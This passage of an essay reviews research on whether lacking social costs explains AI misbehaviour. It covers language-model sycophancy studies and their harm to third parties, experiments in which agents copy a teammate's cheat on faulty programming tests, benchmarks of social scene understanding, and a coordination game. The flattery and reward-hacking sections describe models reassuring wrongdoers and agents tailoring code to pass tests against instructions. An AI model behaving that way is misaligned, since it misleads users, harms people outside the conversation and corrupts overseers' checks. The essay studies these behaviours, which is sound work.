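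This route is slow and selective. A company will notice a joke that thousands of people share, but it may never hear about one that hurt a widow who said nothing. It also has more reason to prevent complaints than to prevent offence, and users may not complain about everything that harms them, such as flattery they enjoy. A developer that trains against complaints may therefore teach its model what customers object to, just as a grader can teach a model what earns a high score.

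## How AI systems behave where social costs guide people

Language models flatter users far more than human advisers do. Many also copy each other's cheating, even when they can see that it led to a penalty, and in 2025 they were poor at judging what to do in filmed social situations. Nobody has shown that models bear social costs as people do, but in most of these cases, more ordinary causes, such as training on users' approval or a lack of visual information, fit the details better than the absence of those costs.

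If no model bears social costs, the absence of those costs cannot explain why one model misbehaves and another doesn't, or why the same model behaves well after a small change to its prompt. It could still explain why nothing restrained the misbehaviour.

### Flattery

The chatbots that Browning and LeCun criticised were often offensive. Later models more often err by being too agreeable. In an example from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), someone found no bins in a park, left bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. A human adviser replied that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that the person was not at fault and praised their intention to clean up.

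The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the self-image people want to keep up in front of others. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call it social sycophancy when a model protects a user's face too much. The final version of their study, *ELEPHANT*, compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions, such as how a new mother can be more confident about making friends. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the answers, after checking that it agreed with human annotators at least 83% of the time.

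| What the answer does | Human advisers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures users that their feelings or views are valid | 22% | 72% |
| Hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 21% | 84% |
| Accepts the assumptions behind the question | 60% | 88% |

The gap was just as large when other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault, using only posts where readers had blamed the poster. The models reassured these posters 50 percentage points more often than human commenters did, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did so at about the human rate.

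A model that reassures someone whom Reddit blames may have different standards from Reddit's. To check this, the researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit readers had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

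This doesn't fully separate flattery from leniency. A judge who cleared 70% of authors at random would clear both sides in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) without flattering anyone. The guest's version of the dinner might also leave out the details that made the host's version convincing.

In another test, the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a character in the story. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o reassured both sides dropped from 69% to 29%. But it still cleared both sides in 35% of the pairs, down from 40%, and for Llama 3.3 70B the figure hardly changed (67% and 68%). So much of the comforting language depends on the user being in the story, but the models would excuse most of the same people even if somebody else were asking.

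### Whose approval the adviser needs

Cheng and colleagues suggest that human advisers flatter less than models do because they are accountable to others. A friend who advises the guest may know the host too, and will have to live with the results if the quarrel gets worse. A model has no such ties. This is a sensible argument about friends, but it does not explain the gap in the study, where the human advisers were mostly strangers on the internet. They had no ties to anyone in the story either, and still flattered much less.

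Social costs can also lead people to flatter others. The guest's friend may tell him the joke was fine because she is afraid of losing him, and an adviser who faced no social costs might well be blunter. How much an adviser flatters depends largely on whose disapproval the adviser has to worry about. Onlookers vote on a Reddit commenter's advice, whereas the people who rate a model's answers usually judge them from the user's side, and the host isn't one of the raters.

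Training on approval is therefore the obvious rival explanation, and some direct evidence supports it. Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of answers that developers use for training. On advice questions, the preferred answer reassured the user in 38% of cases and the other answer in 33%. Training can amplify a small but consistent preference, but this five-point difference is much smaller than the 50-point gap between models and people. Preferred answers were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions (18% against 19%), so approval does not seem to explain why models accept them. Models may do so because developers train them to answer immediately instead of asking for missing facts.

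The researchers also retrained Llama 3 8B on pairs of answers, marking the less reassuring answer as better wherever human advisers had not reassured the asker. On new advice questions, the model's rate of reassurance fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. Changing the training preferences was enough to remove this kind of flattery, without giving the model a reputation or anything else to lose. This is good evidence for the rival explanation, but it does not prove that the original preferences caused the flattery. The same method did not stop the model from accepting users' assumptions.

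The people harmed by the flattery are often outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsement felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice.

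None of the experiments included a neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. Training on such ratings will produce more flattery, and the ratings don't capture the effects on other people, such as the host who never receives her apology.

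Cheng and colleagues collected the answers for ELEPHANT between March and September 2025, and newer models may flatter less. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, which still reassured users 44 points more often than human advisers did, although OpenAI had said that it worked to reduce flattery in that model. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, sided with both parties less often. DeepSeek R1 has no more social standing than the other models, so something other than social standing must explain the improvement.

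### Copying a cheat that brought a penalty

People learn a lot from what happens to others who break a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how AI agents respond when a teammate cheats. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task by itself.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that gave the wrong answer only for that test's input.

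Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file with its teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then varied what agents could read about the cheat. The rows below come from three separate experiments, so the fairest comparisons are between the first two rows and between the last two.

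| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat with no mark | 64% |
| The same, with a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |

The line about the audit reduced cheating, and the honest teammate's warning reduced it more, although the warning carried no sanction and only named the faulty test and repeated the rule. Someone who thinks social costs are missing here will point to the second row, where two thirds of the agents cheated despite a teammate's penalty. Such a penalty threatens only someone who could suffer the same. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had no more to lose than the other agents, but it never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84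 times it saw a cheat accepted.

Vaid considers two other explanations. One is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. When lone agents were told in a single sentence that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. The other is that a teammate's cheat shows agents a method that works when every honest attempt fails. Most agents copied the cheat even when the file marked it as rejected, which permission can't explain. In one experiment, lone agents also cheated more often after seeing an unsigned working cheat (12 of 60, compared with 4 of 60). Both explanations are probably partly right.

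The agents did not seem to acquire a lasting habit. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

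Vaid did not test people, but cites research showing that people also break rules more readily when they see signs that others have. Seeing someone else penalized also influences people, as in the electric shock experiments. In Young's rhyming contest, which is closer to the agents' situation, seeing an ashamed player made people about a quarter less likely to copy his trick. The line about the audit reduced copying among agents by slightly more than a quarter.

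The two tasks are too different to compare directly, and the trick in the contest was open to everyone, while the agents' instructions forbade the cheat. Still, these figures are no evidence that agents respond less than people to someone else's disgrace. The bigger difference is in how many agents copied the cheat in the first place. A researcher could test whether having something to lose would stop them by telling some agents that cheating will lose them access to later tasks, and by showing them a teammate's penalty with and without the code that led to it.

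### Judging a scene on film

The dinner guest had to notice the host looking down at her plate, whereas a written scenario describes such cues for the model. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models on 250 three-second clips of everyday actions in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*. At least ten people had rated each clip on questions such as whether the people in it were communicating and how pleasant the scene was.

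The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it processed the clips. They used 200 of the clips to fit a formula that predicted people's ratings from this activity, then tested it on the other 50. Many of the image and video models predicted physical features well, such as how large the space was, but predicted the social ratings poorly. Language models given only one-sentence descriptions of the clips, written by people, were better on average at predicting ratings of whether people were acting together and how intense the scene felt. Most of these language models still fell short of the level of agreement between people.

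Nearly all of these models were image-recognition systems, not chatbots, so the results are weak evidence of what a current assistant can see. Missing social costs also explain the results poorly. The language models faced no more of these costs than the image models did, yet a sentence from a human viewer gave them much of what the image models lacked. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) proposes that the missing information is about bodies. People judge whether two others are interacting from cues such as where they look and whether they touch, and most vision models fail to capture these cues.

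*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on what someone should do next, using 1,853 questions about video clips filmed from a participant's point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the person filming has to weigh helping against staying safe. The best answer is to get to dry ground first. For each question, a model chose one of five actions and one of five reasons. People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always picking the same option would have scored 25.3%.

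The researchers read the models' written reasoning on 100 of the questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor judgement about norms and fewer than 25% to misreading the picture. Some of the errors attributed to judgement may instead reflect what the models could not see or hear, because they were given one frame per second, with all the frames joined into a single image and no sound. A model could miss a wince that happened between two frames and then seem to reason badly about a scene it had described correctly. The researchers had also removed questions that a model could answer without the video, which made the test harder for models in particular.

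Rezaei and colleagues point out that people learn such norms through feedback and trial and error, while the web contains few examples of norms in physical settings for models to learn from. Lack of feedback and lack of examples are separate problems, and the researchers have some evidence about the second. When they gave GPT-4o five examples from similar situations, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, compared with 41.3% when the five examples were random. Relevant examples therefore helped even though no one corrected the model's mistakes, but its score remained far below the human score.

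Scores on this test were also rising quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.8%, and its o4-mini, released about a year later, scored 50.0%. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the 2025 figures are not evidence that the best current models still have this gap.

### Deciding who goes first

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a computer game to study how two people settle who goes first. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both want to cross the same spot. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, the driver ends the round on −100 and the pedestrian on −150. A round takes about six seconds, and 96 people played 3,456 rounds against each other.

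Language models respond too slowly to play live, so five small, fast models took over one player for two seconds at a time, at 6,924 points in the recorded games. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick made a collision more likely than the human players had, without improving their own chances of crossing first. GPT-5.4-Mini made a collision less likely but gave way too often. The test is somewhat artificial because the recorded players could not react to the models' moves.

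By comparing rounds that went well with rounds that went badly, Yang and colleagues identified three principles.

- **Make the outcome predictable.** The players should show early on who will go first. The researchers measured uncertainty as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the *p* values are the chances that the pedestrian crosses first, that the vehicle does, or that they collide. If all three are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. If one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each, it is 0.57 bits.
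- **Take complementary roles.** Each player's movements imply some balance between self-interest and consideration, which the researchers expressed as an angle: arctan(reward to the other ÷ reward to oneself). A purely selfish player is at 0° and a purely selfless one at 90°. Rounds went best when the two angles added up to about 90°, for example 20° and 70°. A lower total meant that both were pushing ahead, and a higher one that both were holding back.
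- **Respect the other's advantage.** A player who is nearer or faster usually goes first.

Adding these principles to the prompt improved the play of all five models. The researchers then trained small, fast programs to imitate DeepSeek's decisions under different prompts, and had these programs play live against people. When the program based on the three principles played with a person, their combined score was 43% higher than that of two people playing together, and nearly four times that of a person and the program based on a prompt without guidance.

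Most of that improvement did not require the principles. A program based on a prompt that just put avoiding collisions first came within 12% of the best result, so it also beat pairs of people, by about 28% (1.43 ÷ 1.12). In this game, collisions hurt performance so much that being cautious improves it considerably.

The results count against the idea that an agent must suffer from its mistakes to coordinate well. The human players were competing for money, while the program following written principles had nothing at stake and did better. But the principles came from games in which people had been penalized for collisions, so the program still relied on human experience. When the researchers trained programs to imitate people directly, the one trained only on the best rounds did worse than those that also saw bad rounds, because it never learned how to recover. None of these imitators matched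 the program with written principles. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation cannot recover the norms behind coordination, but four small programs and a few thousand rounds are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

The game also has little to do with disapproval, because the players did not know who their partners were and could not frown at them or refuse to play again. In Bicchieri's terms, who goes first is closer to a convention than to a social norm. The study is therefore better evidence about timing than about the host's silence. The language models were also still too slow for the live game.

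### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test the role of social costs more directly by giving some copies of a model a lasting reputation that affects what they can do later, while keeping training and information the same for all copies. The table gives a version of this comparison for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Explanation from missing social costs | Rival explanation | Test that would separate them |
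|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering users | The model has no ties to the people its advice may hurt | Raters judge answers from the user's side | Train copies on ratings from users, from onlookers or from the other party, and give half of each group a lasting reputation |
| Accepting a user's assumptions | Nobody blames the model if they turn out to be false | Developers reward answering more than asking | Reward some copies for asking about missing facts, and let others lose users' trust after bad advice |
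| Copying a teammate's penalised cheat | The penalty is no threat to the agent | The cheat provides permission or a method that works | Show the penalty with and without the code, to agents that can and cannot lose access to later tasks |
| Misreading filmed social scenes | The model has never had to notice disapproval | The input leaves out posture, sound and brief movements | Add the missing input for some copies, and give others feedback on their social mistakes |
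| Choosing the wrong action in a filmed situation | Nobody has corrected the model for such mistakes | It has seen too few relevant examples | Give one copy more examples, and another the same examples with penalties for its own errors |
| Poor timing with a live partner | Collisions cost the model nothing | It responds too slowly, or has no clear principles to follow | Compare equally fast programs that learn from written principles, from penalties or from both |
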